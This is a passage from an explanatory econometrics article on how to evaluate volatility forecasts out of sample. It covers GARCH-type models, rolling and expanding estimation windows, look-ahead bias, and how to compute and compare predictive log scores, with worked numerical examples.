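# Evaluating volatility forecasts out of sample with a rolling window and the predictive log-likelihood

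## Returns, volatility and density forecasts

The volatility of a financial asset is the typical size of its price movements over some period, usually a day. Banks forecast it to judge how much they could lose by tomorrow, and traders need it to price options. A volatility model is a statistical rule that turns past prices into a volatility forecast, and econometricians have proposed several hundred of them since the early 1980s. A common way to compare models is to have each one forecast the probability distribution of the next day's price change, day after day, and record the density it assigned to the change that occurred. The predictive log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of those densities over all the days.

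### The return and its conditional variance

Let C_t be an asset's closing price on day t. The daily return, in percent, is

r_t = 100 × (ln C_t − ln C_{t−1}).

An index that closes at 5,000 one day and 5,050 the next has a log return of 0.995%, close to the ordinary percentage change of 1%. Daily returns average near zero but vary widely. In *Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a mean daily return of 0.034% and a standard deviation of 1.185% for the S&P 500 between January 2004 and May 2026. The lowest daily return in that period was −12.8% and the highest was 11.0%.

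The scatter of returns varies over time. Large moves in either direction tend to follow large moves, and small moves tend to follow small ones. Econometricians call this volatility clustering, and Bollerslev (2023), in *The story of GARCH*, traces an early description of it to a 1963 paper by Benoit Mandelbrot. Past returns therefore carry very little information about the sign of tomorrow's return but a good deal about its size.

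The thing to forecast, then, is the conditional variance: the variance of a day's return given what was known the day before. In symbols, σ²_t = Var(r_t | F_{t−1}), where F_{t−1} stands for all the information available at the close of day t−1. Its square root, σ_t, is the volatility. (The 1.185% above is something else, an average over two decades of calm and panic.)

Most volatility models share one equation for the return:

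r_t = μ + σ_t z_t.

Here μ is the mean return, which many models treat as a constant. The innovation z_t is a random draw with mean zero and variance one, independent of the past, so its value cannot be forecast. A model supplies σ_t at the previous close. If μ is zero, a return of −3% could come from a volatility of 1% and a very unlikely draw of −3, or from a volatility of 3% and an ordinary draw of −1.

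### Why nobody observes volatility

We cannot tell from the return alone which of those two days it was, because volatility is "unobserved even ex post" (Fuertes, Izzeldin and Kalotychou, 2008, *On Forecasting Daily Stock Volatility*). Each day yields only one return, which is not enough to compute a variance.

The obvious stand-in for the true variance is the squared return, with the mean subtracted before squaring. It is right on average because z²_t averages one, but on any particular day it equals the true variance multiplied by z²_t, which is often far from one. If the innovations are normal, z²_t is below 0.1 on about a quarter of days and above 2.7 on about a tenth.

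This noise once gave volatility models a bad reputation. Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, fitted a standard model to five years of daily exchange rates and compared its forecasts for the following 260 weekdays with squared returns. The forecasts explained 4.7% of the variation in squared returns for the Deutschmark against the dollar, and 2.6% for the yen. Even a correct model with normal innovations cannot explain more than one third of the variation, and at the estimated parameter values it would have explained 6.4% for the mark and 9.6% for the yen. The mark forecasts were therefore fairly close to the best attainable figure, while the yen forecasts fell further short.

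Realized measures, which estimate a day's variance from prices within the day, are a better benchmark for volatility forecasts. The simplest is realized variance, the sum of squared returns over short intervals, often five minutes. In Andersen and Bollerslev's simulations of the Deutsche mark exchange rate, the mean squared error of the variance estimate fell from 1.138 with one return a day to 0.004 with 288 five-minute returns. The share of the estimate's variation that the same forecasts explained rose to nearly half.

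Realized measures are still estimates, and they cover only the hours when prices are available. Hansen, Huang and Shek (2010) estimated in *Realized GARCH* that the trading session accounts for about three quarters of the full day's volatility in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

### The GARCH(1,1) recursion

A forecaster who cannot see σ_t has to infer it from data that are visible. Before the 1980s the usual tool was a moving standard deviation, say over the last 22 trading days. Engle, in *GARCH 101*, objects that this gives equal weight to every day of the past month and none at all to the day before it began. Engle's own ARCH model of 1982 (autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, the last word meaning a variance that changes) let the data determine the weights on past squared returns. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, added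 past conditional variances to the equation, and the simplest version of the result, GARCH(1,1), is still the standard benchmark:

σ²_{t+1} = ω + α(r_t − μ)² + βσ²_t.

The coefficient α multiplies today's squared surprise and so determines how strongly the variance forecast reacts to news, while β determines how much of today's variance carries over into tomorrow's. The constant ω keeps the variance from decaying to zero. If α + β is below one, forecasts return to the long-run variance, ω/(1 − α − β). Tomorrow's variance is then a weighted average of the long-run variance, today's squared surprise and today's variance, with weights 1 − α − β, α and β.

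Engle illustrates this with a trader who knows that the long-run volatility is 1%, had forecast 2% for today, and has just seen an unexpected return of 3%. With weights of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90, which Engle describes as typical of daily data, the new variance is 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 9 + 0.90 × 4 = 4.34, a volatility of 2.08%. A return 1.5 times the forecast volatility therefore raises the forecast by only 0.08 percentage points.

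Shocks to volatility fade slowly in a GARCH model. For the mark, Andersen and Bollerslev estimated α at 0.068 and β at 0.898, which sum to 0.966. The gap between the forecast and the long-run variance therefore shrinks by 3.4% with each day the forecast looks further ahead, and half of it is left after about 20 trading days. The model's weakness is that its forecasts take many days to catch up when volatility jumps to a new level, because a single squared return is such a poor signal of volatility that α has to be small.

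Realized GARCH deals with this by replacing the squared return with a realized measure. It also adds an equation that relates the realized measure to the conditional variance, so that the model describes both returns and the realized measure. In one version that Hansen and colleagues fitted to SPY, the coefficient is 0.63 on yesterday's realized measure and 0.29 on yesterday's variance, almost the reverse of the weighting in Engle's example. The realized measure gets more weight because it is a more precise signal, and the forecast therefore adjusts much faster.

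### From a variance to a density

A volatility forecast alone doesn't determine the probability of an extreme return, because distributions with the same variance can assign different probabilities to extreme days. If a model forecasts volatility of 1% for tomorrow, the forecaster must also assume a distribution for the innovation z_t to calculate the probability of a fall of more than 4%.

The earliest models assumed a normal distribution. With a mean of zero and a volatility forecast of 1%, a fall of more than 4% would then occur on about one day in 31,600, or once in 125 years of trading. The usual alternative is the Student-t distribution, which Bollerslev proposed in 1987. It has fatter tails, and extreme days become more frequent as its degrees of freedom, ν, decrease. The variance exists only if ν exceeds 2, and modellers rescale the distribution so that the variance is one. With the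 same volatility forecast and ν at 8, close to the 8.2 that Zhao and colleagues estimate for the FTSE index of British shares, a fall of more than 4% would occur on about one day in 1,170. Both distributions are symmetric, which is a simplification, since large falls in stock indices tend to be more extreme than large rises.

Engle shows how the assumed distribution of innovations affects a portfolio's estimated losses. In March 2000, a GARCH model forecast a next-day volatility of 1.46% for a $1,000,000 portfolio. With normal innovations, the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred was $33,977. Using the model's past residuals, which had a fatter tail than the normal distribution, raised this estimate to $39,996.

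A density forecast is a full probability distribution for the next return. Hansen and Lunde (2001), in *A Comparison of Volatility Models*, separate it into three parts: the conditional mean, the conditional variance, and the density g of the innovation. The forecast density at a return r is then g((r − μ)/σ_t)/σ_t, which is the innovation distribution shifted by the mean and stretched by the volatility. Comparing density forecasts therefore means comparing all three parts at once. Econometricians often assume normal innovations when estimating GARCH models, even though they do not believe the assumption. The variance estimates can still be accurate in large samples if the variance equation is right, but the density forecast will have the wrong shape if the innovations are not normal.

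In score-driven models, the innovation distribution also determines how the variance responds to news. These models usually track the logarithm of the variance and update it each day with the derivative of that day's log-likelihood with respect to the log variance. Under normal innovations the derivative is (z²_t − 1)/2, which grows without limit, but under Student-t innovations it levels off. After a return five volatilities from the mean, it is 12 under normal innovations and about 3.1 under Student-t innovations with ν at 8 (before each model multiplies it by its own estimated coefficient). With Student-t innovations, one crash therefore need not inflate the forecasts for weeks. Statisticians call this derivative the "score". It is an input to the forecast and is different from the scores used to evaluate forecasts.

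### The log score, and why fit is weak evidence

The grade in question here is the log score. If f_t is the density forecast for day t, and r_t the return that occurred, then

log score on day t = ln f_t(r_t).

The predictive log-likelihood is the log of the forecast density at the observed return, and higher values are better. With returns measured in percent, a normal forecast with mean zero and a volatility of 1% has a density of 0.399 at a return of zero, which gives a score of −0.92, and a density of 0.054 at a return of 2%, which gives a score of −2.92. The calculation uses only the forecast and the observed return, so it needs no estimate of the true variance, which can't be observed.

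Researchers also use this quantity to estimate a model. Under maximum likelihood, they run the recursion through the estimation sample with trial values of ω, α and β, compute the log density of each return, and adjust the values to maximize the sum, which is the total log score on returns they already have. A high in-sample score therefore partly reflects this fitting. Adding a parameter can never lower the best attainable fit, since setting the new parameter to zero gives the smaller model. Some of the improvement may reflect a lasting feature of the market, but some will be an accident of the sample.

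Researchers therefore evaluate out-of-sample forecasts, which use no data from after the forecast origin, the last day whose data the forecaster may use. Hansen and Lunde compared 330 volatility models on the Deutschmark exchange rate and IBM's share price. In most of the models with additional lags, the coefficients on those lags were significant in the estimation sample, but out of sample these models rarely did better than the same models with fewer lags. No model forecast volatility significantly better than plain GARCH(1,1) on either series. The tests did have some power, since they clearly rejected a simple ARCH model as the benchmark. However, all 330 models used only daily returns. When Hansen and colleagues added realized measures, the log-likelihood of the returns was higher than under a standard GARCH model, both in the estimation sample and in the eight months after it. The gains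 from better information seem to carry over to new data more reliably than the gains from a more elaborate formula.

Zhao and colleagues fitted six score-driven models to the FTSE, and the model that fitted best did not forecast best. On the estimation sample, 2004 to 2019, it had a mean log score of −1.2858 per day. (They report the negative of the log score; the signs here are reversed.) Over the forecasting period, January 2020 to May 2026, with each model re-estimated daily on a moving window of past data, it came third, at −1.2101. The model that came first, at −1.2078, had ranked fourth in fit. These gaps are small, and fit was still of some use as a guide, since the model with normal innovations came last in both periods. All six models also scored higher on the new data than on the data used to fit them. This hardly shows skill; the first period was probably harder, since it contains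 the financial crisis of 2008. The level of a log score depends heavily on the days in the sample, so a comparison between models is fair only when they forecast the same days.

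## How a rolling window produces a forecast for each day

Researchers make out-of-sample forecasts by repeating a short procedure at each day's close.

### One turn of the loop

Let R be the length of the window in trading days, and let day t be the forecast origin. At the close of day t, the steps are:

1. Take the R returns from day t − R + 1 to day t.
2. Find the parameters that maximize the log-likelihood of those returns.
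3. Run the variance recursion through the window with these parameters, up to day t. This gives the variance forecast σ²_{t+1}.
4. Combine σ²_{t+1} with the estimated mean and the innovation distribution, and save the resulting density forecast.
5. Wait for the return on day t + 1 and record the log of the saved density at that return.
6. Add day t + 1 to the window, drop the oldest day, and start again.

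Suppose that step 2 gives a GARCH(1,1) model the parameters ω = 0.02, α = 0.08 and β = 0.90, with a mean of zero. Today's variance was 1.2 and today's return was −2%. Then

σ²_{t+1} = 0.02 + 0.08 × (−2)² + 0.90 × 1.2 = 0.02 + 0.32 + 1.08 = 1.42.

Taking the square root of the variance forecast gives a volatility forecast of 1.19%, up from 1.10% today. If the innovations are normal, the density forecast for tomorrow is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1.19%.

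The recursion also needs a variance for the first day of the window, which can't be observed. A common choice is the average squared return over the window. In a long window the choice has little effect on the forecast, because each day multiplies the effect of the starting value by β. If β is 0.90, less than 0.00003 of that effect remains after 100 days.

With a window of R days, a series of N returns yields N − R forecasts. In *Density Forecasts and the Leverage Effect*, Catania and Nonejad (2016) used 30,921 daily returns on the Dow Jones index, from 1902 to 2016. Their window of 1,000 days left 29,921 forecasts for each model. They refitted all eight models at every step, for a total of nearly 240,000 fits.

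### Refitting and updating

Refitting (step 2) changes the parameters, while updating (step 3) puts the newest return into the recursion and can leave the parameters as they are. Refitting can be slow and an update takes one line of arithmetic, so many researchers update every day and refit only occasionally.

A researcher who refits every 40 days would keep the values 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90 for 40 days but would still update the variance forecast daily. If the return on the day after the example is 0.5%, the next variance forecast is 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 1.42 = 1.32. Without these updates, the forecasts would drift back towards the long-run level, and the volatility forecast for the 40th day would be 1.09% even if the market had crashed on the 39th.

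Yao, Chi and Gao (2026), in *Structured SDEs for Realized GARCH*, re-estimate the parameters monthly for each of 17 stock indices. Their window covers half of each index's data, say W days. They estimate the parameters on days 1 to W and use them to forecast days W + 1 to W + 21. Then they refit on days 22 to W + 21 and forecast the next 21 days. By the end of each block the parameters are 20 days out of date, but the variance is current because every forecast starts from the latest day's realized variance.

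### Rolling, expanding and fixed samples

The loop above uses a rolling window. With an expanding window, the researcher adds each new day and keeps all the earlier ones. With a fixed scheme, the researcher estimates the parameters only once. In all three schemes, the researcher updates the variance every day.

| Scheme | Estimation days for a forecast of day 1,501 | Estimation days for a forecast of day 3,001 |
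|---|---|---|
| Rolling, R = 1,000 | 501 to 1,500 | 2,001 to 3,000 |
| Expanding | 1 to 1,500 | 1 to 3,000 |
| Fixed | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |

Choosing a window length means balancing estimation noise against outdated data. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so a 250-day window gives standard errors about four times as large as those from a 4,000-day window. But old returns may come from a market that behaved differently. By 2016, an expanding sample of the Dow Jones data would have combined returns from 1902 with those from the previous week.

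A simplified case shows where the balance lies. Suppose that an estimate has a sampling variance of c/R, and that the true parameter drifts steadily by d per day. An estimate that gives all R days equal weight lags about R/2 days behind the truth, so its expected squared error is

c/R + (dR/2)².

As the window length R grows, the noise shrinks and the error from the lag increases. Their sum is smallest at R = (2c/d²)^(1/3), where d is the speed at which the parameter drifts. If the parameter drifts eight times more slowly, the best window is four times as long. The best window is also longer for a parameter that is harder to estimate (a larger c). Nobody knows c or d beforehand, and the best window would differ between parameters of the same model.

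Engle's objection to the equal weights in a moving standard deviation also applies to parameters estimated on a rolling window. A crash counts in full for R days and then drops out of the sample, so the estimates can jump on a day when nothing unusual happened in the market. Researchers accept this partly because some tests of forecast accuracy assume an estimation sample of fixed length.

### How long the window should be

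Published window lengths vary widely. *Risk forecasting using Long Short-Term Memory Mixture Density Networks* (2025) tests a neural network against benchmark models with a 250-day window because the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, require at least a year of observations. Zhao and colleagues use between 3,921 and 4,102 days, depending on the market. A regulatory minimum is a poor reason to estimate a GARCH model on only 250 days of data. If a new model beats a benchmark with a window that short, part of its lead may come from noise in the benchmark's parameter estimates.

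Brownlees, Engle and Kelly compared window lengths in *A practical guide to volatility forecasting through calm and storm*. Their base strategy for the S&P 500 used all data since 1990 and refit the models every week. They changed one element of this strategy at a time and forecast 2001 to 2008 with five GARCH-family models. The alternatives included two rolling windows, the shorter of which was four years long.

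The table shows some of the one-day-ahead results from the paper's *Online Appendix*. The figures are percentage improvements in QLIKE, a loss for variance forecasts, so a negative number means a worse forecast. TARCH is a GARCH model in which a fall in price raises the variance more than an equal rise. The column headings also give the stand-in for the true variance.

| Change to the base strategy | GARCH, squared returns | GARCH, realized variance | TARCH, squared returns | TARCH, realized variance |
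|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter rolling window | −0.71 | +0.97 | −0.86 | +5.80 |
| Longer rolling window | −0.71 | −8.95 | −1.06 | −10.58 |
| Monthly refitting | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.01 | −0.12 |
| Daily refitting | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.01 | +0.05 |

Both rolling windows did slightly worse than the full sample when forecasts were compared with squared returns. Against realized variance, which is much more precise, the shorter window did better than the full sample and the longer one did much worse. The 5.80% gain for TARCH is statistically significant. At a one-month horizon, both windows did worse than the full sample under plain GARCH, by 10% and 21% against realized variance. The appendix labels the two windows differently in its text and its tables, but according to the text, the longer one did worst. The significance tests covered only improvements on the base strategy, so they don't show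 whether the losses were larger than chance would explain.

The medium window came last, which is odd. Brownlees and colleagues point to the TARCH estimates, which drifted slowly over the eight years without a clear break. In periods of distress, weight shifted from past variance to recent falls. The short window captured some of this shift, but its estimates were noisier. The medium window missed most of it, and its estimates were still less precise than those from the full sample.

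Under the formula above, the middle one of three windows is never the worst, so steady drift cannot fully explain the pattern. Parameters that fluctuate around a stable level could produce it. A very long sample would then estimate that level precisely, and a short window would pick up part of the current deviation. A medium window would mostly pick up deviations that had since reversed.

These results concern variance forecasts for a single index. The log score also depends on the shape of the innovation distribution, whose tails are especially hard to estimate. In *Density prediction of stock index returns using GARCH models*, Hoogerheide, Ardia and Corré (2012) scored 600 daily density forecasts from ten-year rolling windows. They note that even with more than 2,500 returns, a few extreme days may strongly influence the estimated Student-t degrees of freedom. A 2,500-day window contains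 about 25 returns from the lowest 1% of the distribution, compared with two or three in a 250-day window. Researchers who evaluate whole densities therefore have more reason to prefer a long window than the QLIKE results suggest.

### How often to refit

The refitting interval matters much less than the window, at least for GARCH models with plenty of data. In the table above, switching from weekly to monthly or daily refitting changes the loss by at most about 0.1%. The 0.05% gain for TARCH from daily refitting is statistically significant but far too small to be useful. The only large effect in the one-day QLIKE results was for EGARCH, which models the logarithm of the variance. Daily refitting made its forecasts 4.75% worse against realized variance, perhaps because the numerical search for its parameters sometimes failed.

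Ardia and Hoogerheide (2013), in *GARCH Models for Daily Stock Returns*, studied the question on a larger scale, using S&P 500 stocks from 2000 to 2012. They refitted models daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly and tested forecasts of Value-at-Risk, a low quantile of the return distribution, and Expected Shortfall, the expected return at or below that quantile. For each schedule, they estimated the percentage of stocks for which a model's forecasts were correct. Daily refitting improved this percentage only marginally, and the 90% confidence bands overlapped.

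The innovation distribution made far more difference. A GARCH model that responds more strongly to price falls than to rises, with an innovation density estimated from the data, gave correct forecasts for 90% to 95% of the stocks. Normal and Student-t innovations gave significantly worse results, especially for Expected Shortfall. On this evidence, time is better spent on the shape of the distribution than on daily refits.

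Moving a 1,000-day window forward by one day replaces only a thousandth of its data, so the estimates barely change. Twenty-one days make up 8% of a 250-day window but only 1% of a 2,000-day one, so frequent refitting should matter more when the window is short.

*Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) provides more recent evidence on whether to refit at all. In a hidden Markov model, the market switches between unobserved states, each with its own return distribution. The test covered 572 days of SPY, the S&P 500 fund. When an 18-state model kept its initial parameters, returns fell below its 5% Value-at-Risk on 4.55% of days. When the model was refitted every 63 days on a 1,260-day window, the share was 3.32%, further from the intended 5%. The difference is only seven days, 26 against 19, so it is weak evidence against refitting. A three-state model with the same refitting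 schedule and window had a share of 5.07%.

### How later data leak into a forecast

The loop keeps later returns out of the parameter estimates, but those returns can still affect the forecasts through choices the researcher makes outside the loop. Econometricians call this look-ahead bias. It usually makes forecasts look better than they could have been at the time.

It is easy to use future data by mistake when scaling returns. Many models need returns with the mean removed, and neural networks usually need inputs of a standard size. If a researcher computes one standard deviation from the whole series, the inputs for a forecast in 2019 already reflect the crash of March 2020. Using the mean of the whole series matters less because it is close to zero. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by recomputing the mean and standard deviation in each window.

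The same rule applies to dimension reduction, which condenses many predictors into a few. Principal components, for example, are weighted sums of the predictors that capture as much of their joint variation as possible. Weights computed from the full sample would reflect joint movements after the forecast origin, so the researcher should compute the weights within each window and then apply them to the data at that origin.

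A forecaster needs to choose model settings on a separate stretch of earlier data. To choose the size of their network, Zhao and colleagues trained five candidates on S&P 500 data from 2004 to 2015 and compared their log scores from 2016 to 2019. The best candidate had 97 parameters and a mean score of −1.0077, while the largest had 1,153 parameters and a mean score of −1.0098. They then used the best design in all eight markets from 2020 onwards, so no test day influenced the choice.

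Window length is also a setting, though an easy one to overlook. A researcher who tries ten lengths on the test days and reports the best tends to overstate its score. If all ten were equally good and their mean scores varied independently, the best would be about 1.5 standard errors too high by chance. Real windows overlap, so their scores move together and the bias is smaller. To avoid it, the researcher can choose the length on earlier days or fix a rule in advance, as Yao and colleagues did by setting the window to half of each sample.

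When a model uses data from several markets, matching the data by date can let later information into a forecast. New York opens hours after Tokyo has closed, so Tuesday's return on the S&P 500 is not available until Wednesday morning in Tokyo. A model that uses it to forecast Tuesday's return on the Nikkei is using a figure that was not yet known when Tokyo closed. The safe practice is to record when each figure became available and use only figures that were available before the forecast origin.

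If a researcher fills in a missing holiday price by interpolating between its neighbours, the filled value depends on a later price. Carrying the last price forward avoids this but creates returns of exactly zero, which inflate every model's score. Zhao and colleagues keep each market on its own trading calendar and leave out days without a closing price.

Even the choice of assets can depend on the future. In a second exercise, Catania and Nonejad used data from 2004 to 2014 on 432 stocks taken from the S&P 500 as it stood in January 2016. Lehman Brothers, which collapsed in 2008, could not be in this sample. Leaving out such companies removes some of the worst daily returns, which may favour models with thin tails, although it doesn't put any particular future return into a model's data. Choosing stocks from the index's members at each forecast origin would avoid the problem.

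### What neural models add

Researchers who fit a GARCH(1,1) model to the same window by maximum likelihood should get nearly the same parameters. A neural network's weights also depend on random starting values and the length of training, so the researcher has to decide how to set both before starting the rolling forecasts.

Zhao and colleagues train each network from scratch at every forecast origin. Yao and colleagues, whose model is a system of stochastic differential equations trained with the same kind of optimizer, start each refit from the previous estimates, which lets them cut training from 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) to 300. This saves time, but if the shorter training is incomplete, returns that have left the window may still influence the parameters. The window is then in effect longer than its stated length, although no future data leaks into the forecast.

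The amount of training can matter almost as much as the choice of distribution. On the FTSE estimation sample, Zhao and colleagues raised the mean log score of one neural version from −1.2999 to −1.2868 by training its network for 200 epochs instead of 30. That gain of 0.0131 is close to the 0.0146 they got by replacing normal with Student-t innovations in the standard model. More training improves the fit to past data, but beyond some point it makes the forecasts worse. A researcher cannot use the test days to find that point, so Zhao and colleagues fixed both training lengths in advance and reported each as a separate model.

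Random starts add noise that researchers cannot detect from a single run. Yao and colleagues repeated their exercise with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random draws. The gap in QLIKE between the best and worst seed averaged 0.0012 across the 17 indices, which is larger than some of the differences under study. For example, when they removed the correlation between return shocks and volatility shocks from the model, QLIKE changed by less than 0.0012 on 15 of the 17 indices. Researchers can measure this noise by repeating the whole loop with several seeds, but this multiplies the computing time.

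Refitting a network for every forecast day takes a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues had about 1,600 forecast days in each of eight markets, or nearly 13,000 windows. For each window they trained a network for 200 epochs and then ran two rounds of 30 joint updates, for a total of more than three million training steps. Refitting every 21 days, as Yao and colleagues did, would have reduced the total to about 160,000. Neither study varied the refitting interval, so it is unclear whether monthly refitting works as well for models of this kind as it does for GARCH models.

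## Computing the daily scores and their sum

After step 5 of the loop, the researcher has a saved density and an observed return, and a short formula turns them into a log score. Comparing published totals is harder than computing a score, because researchers add up, rescale and abbreviate the daily scores in different ways.

### The score of a scaled density

Let p be the density of the innovation. A narrow band of returns of width d around r_t corresponds to a band of innovations of width d/σ_t around z_t = (r_t − μ)/σ_t. The probability of a return in that band is therefore about p(z_t) × d/σ_t. Dividing by d gives the forecast density of the return, p(z_t)/σ_t, and its logarithm is

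log score = ln p(z_t) − ln σ_t.

The first term depends only on the size of the return relative to the forecast volatility. The second term penalizes wide forecasts. The area under a density is one, so a density that is twice as wide is half as high, which lowers the score by ln 2, or about 0.69, for the same z_t.

Without the second term, a forecaster could raise the score by forecasting an enormous volatility. Suppose the return is 2%, the mean is zero and the innovations are normal. With a volatility forecast of 1%, the first term is −2.92 and the second is zero. With a forecast of 100%, the return is small relative to the forecast, so the first term rises to −0.92, but the second term is −4.61 and the score falls to −5.52.

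For normal innovations the full formula is

log score = −½ ln(2π) − ln σ_t − z_t²/2,

where ½ ln(2π) is 0.919. On any single day this score would be highest if the forecast volatility happened to equal the absolute size of the return (after subtracting the mean).

For Student-t innovations with unit variance it is

log score = ln Γ((ν+1)/2) − ln Γ(ν/2) − ½ ln(π(ν−2)) − ln σ_t − ((ν+1)/2) ln(1 + z_t²/(ν−2)),

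where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. With ν at 8 this comes to −0.806 − ln σ_t − 4.5 ln(1 + z_t²/6). At the same volatility, it is higher than the normal score when the return is within 0.72 volatilities of the mean or more than 2.46 volatilities away, and lower in between.

The ν − 2 in the formula comes from rescaling the Student-t distribution to unit variance. This is easy to get wrong because statistical software usually supplies the unscaled distribution, whose variance is ν/(ν−2). With ν at 8, that variance is 1.33, so a researcher who puts z_t straight into the unscaled density scores a forecast with 15% more volatility than the model's.

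### Skewed and reconstructed densities

The same correction works for any innovation density. Take a raw density q with mean m and standard deviation a. The version with mean zero and variance one is p(z) = a q(m + az), so the log score becomes

ln a + ln q(m + a z_t) − ln σ_t.

The unit-variance Student-t is the case where m is zero and a is the square root of ν/(ν−2). With a skewed density, m is generally not zero, and leaving it out would shift the forecast mean. A skewed density also gives a 2% fall and a 2% rise different scores, even if the mean forecast is zero.

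Zhao and colleagues have no formula for p in their neural models, because the network gives only the slope of the negative log density. They integrate this slope to get a function H, take the exponential of −H, and divide by the total area C so that the result integrates to one. Then they compute m and a for this raw density and standardize it as above. The log score is

ln a − H(m + a z_t) − ln C − ln σ_t.

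The area has to include the tails, where there are few or no returns to train on. Zhao and colleagues hold the slope constant beyond a boundary on each side, which gives the density exponential tails and keeps the area finite.

Since C comes from numerical integration, any error in it goes into the score of every day. If the computed area were 0.23% too small, each score would be 0.0023 too high. That is the whole gap between the first and third models in their FTSE forecasts. A researcher can check this cheaply by integrating the finished density again on a finer grid. (Models that yield only simulated returns need a different method to get a density at all.)

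### Five days of scores

In the example below, both models assume a mean of zero and normal innovations. Model A forecasts a volatility of 1% every day, while Model B's forecast varies.

| Day | Return (%) | A: volatility | A: log score | B: volatility | B: log score | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −1.00 | 0.8 | −0.82 | −0.18 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.64 | 0.8 | −1.82 | +0.18 |
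| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.92 | 1.1 | −1.02 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −2.92 | 1.1 | −2.67 | −0.25 |
| 5 | −0.6 | 1.0 | −1.10 | 1.5 | −1.40 | +0.31 |
| Total | | | −7.58 | | −7.73 | +0.15 |

Model B's volatility forecast for day 4 was 1.1. The return was 2.0/1.1 = 1.82 volatilities from the mean, so ln p(z) is −0.919 − 1.653 = −2.572. Subtracting ln 1.1, which is 0.095, gives a score of −2.667.

Model B gained on day 1, when its forecast was low and the return was small, and lost about as much on day 2, when its forecast was the same but the return was larger. It did better on day 4 because its forecast was a little higher. The largest difference came on day 5, when B had raised its forecast to 1.5% and the return was only −0.6%.

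A's lead comes almost entirely from the ln σ terms, which sum to zero for A and 0.150 for B. The z²/2 terms sum to 2.985 for A and 2.987 for B, so the returns were about equally large relative to each model's forecast volatilities. B's volatility forecasts were about 3% higher on (geometric) average, but over these five days that did not make its z²/2 sum smaller than A's.

### Sums, means, signs and units

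Each day's density is conditional on the earlier returns, so the daily scores sum to the log of the joint density that the forecasts gave to the whole sequence. A's lead of 0.152 means its joint density for the five returns was 1.16 times B's. The parameters change as the window rolls, so the total measures the performance of the whole forecasting procedure, including the window and the refitting schedule.

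Researchers add the log densities because the product of the densities soon becomes too small for a computer to store. With a mean score of −1.41 over 1,600 days, the product would be about 10^−980. Double-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about 10^−324 to zero.

The five-day totals look quite different under other reporting conventions:

| What is reported | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
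| Sum of log scores | −7.580 | −7.732 | +0.152 |
| Mean log score | −1.516 | −1.546 | +0.030 |
| Mean with the sign reversed | 1.516 | 1.546 | −0.030 |
| Sum without ½ ln(2π) | −2.985 | −3.137 | +0.152 |
| Sum without ½ ln(2π) or the factor ½ | −5.970 | −6.274 | +0.304 |
| Sum of log scores, returns in decimals | 15.446 | 15.294 | +0.152 |

Averaging the daily log scores makes it easier to compare evaluation periods of different lengths, while summing them shows how much evidence has accumulated. Researchers who report the score beside other losses can reverse its sign so that lower is better.

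The totals in the last row are positive because of the units of the returns. A density is a probability per unit of return. One unit is 1% if returns are in percent and 100% if they are in decimals, so the density in decimals is 100 times as high, and every daily score rises by ln 100, or 4.605. The Student-t model of Zhao and colleagues had a mean log score of −1.4145 on the S&P 500, which would become 3.1907 in decimals. A positive log-likelihood is therefore not a sign of either a mistake or a good model.

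The zero point of a log-likelihood depends on the units of the returns, so percentage improvements in it are meaningless. For example, A's lead is 2% of B's total when returns are in percent and 1% when they are in decimals.

Dropping ½ ln(2π) doesn't affect the comparison between models as long as they all have normal innovations, because it raises every model's daily score by the same 0.919. If the innovation distributions differ, dropping the constants distorts the comparison. Suppose that model A keeps its volatility of 1% but switches to Student-t innovations with ν = 8. Its five-day total becomes −7.69, which is 0.11 below the normal version. If a researcher drops the constants from both versions, 0.919 a day for the normal and 0.806 for the Student-t, the gap appears to be 0.67. In a rolling exercise, the Student-t constant also changes whenever the researcher re-estimates ν, so it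 has to stay in the formula.

### The short form that doubles every difference

Some of the same researchers report a shorter expression in another paper. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Financial Volatility and Risk Forecasting Incorporating a Larger Number of Realized Measures*, evaluate normal models with a "partial" predictive log-likelihood:

−Σ [ln σ_t² + r_t²/σ_t²].

The score −ln σ² − r²/σ² omits the constant and the factor ½ from the Gaussian log-likelihood, so differences between models are twice the differences in log-likelihood. In the five-day example, the r²/σ² terms sum to 5.970 for A and 5.974 for B, and the ln σ² terms sum to 0 for A and 0.300 for B. The totals are therefore −5.970 and −6.274, and A's lead is 0.304 instead of 0.152. Halving a model's total and subtracting 0.919 for each day gives its ordinary predictive log-likelihood, which for A is −2.985 − 4.595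 = −7.580.

The short form probably comes from estimation, where it gives the same parameter estimates as the full form because doubling a function and adding a constant doesn't change where its maximum is. Crisóstomo and Couso (2017), in *Financial density forecasts*, maximize the short form to fit their GARCH models with normal innovations. In evaluation, though, the size of a difference in scores matters, for instance to a reader comparing gains across papers.

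Comparing raw published scores can be misleading, as two papers on the S&P 500 show. Both report the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. For a standard realized GARCH model, the 2024 paper reports a total of 1,011.1 from January 2018 to June 2022, or about 0.89 a day over roughly 1,130 trading days. The later neural paper reports 1.4145 for its Student-t model. The realized GARCH model seems far ahead until its daily mean is converted to the full log score, which gives about 1.37. The remaining gap may simply reflect the different evaluation periods, since the neural paper covers 2020 to 2026.

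The word "partial" normally means that the researcher scores the returns and leaves out other variables that the model describes, so it doesn't show which version a paper uses. *Improving volatility forecasts of the Nikkei 225 stock index* (2025) also isolates the likelihood of returns, to put realized and conventional GARCH models on the same scale, but its formula keeps the factor ½ and a constant. The surest check is to look for the ½ in the formula.

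### Models that also describe realized measures

A realized GARCH model supplies a joint density for the day's return and its realized measure, x_t. The log of the joint density splits into two parts:

ln f(r_t, x_t | F_{t−1}) = ln f(r_t | F_{t−1}) + ln f(x_t | r_t, F_{t−1}).

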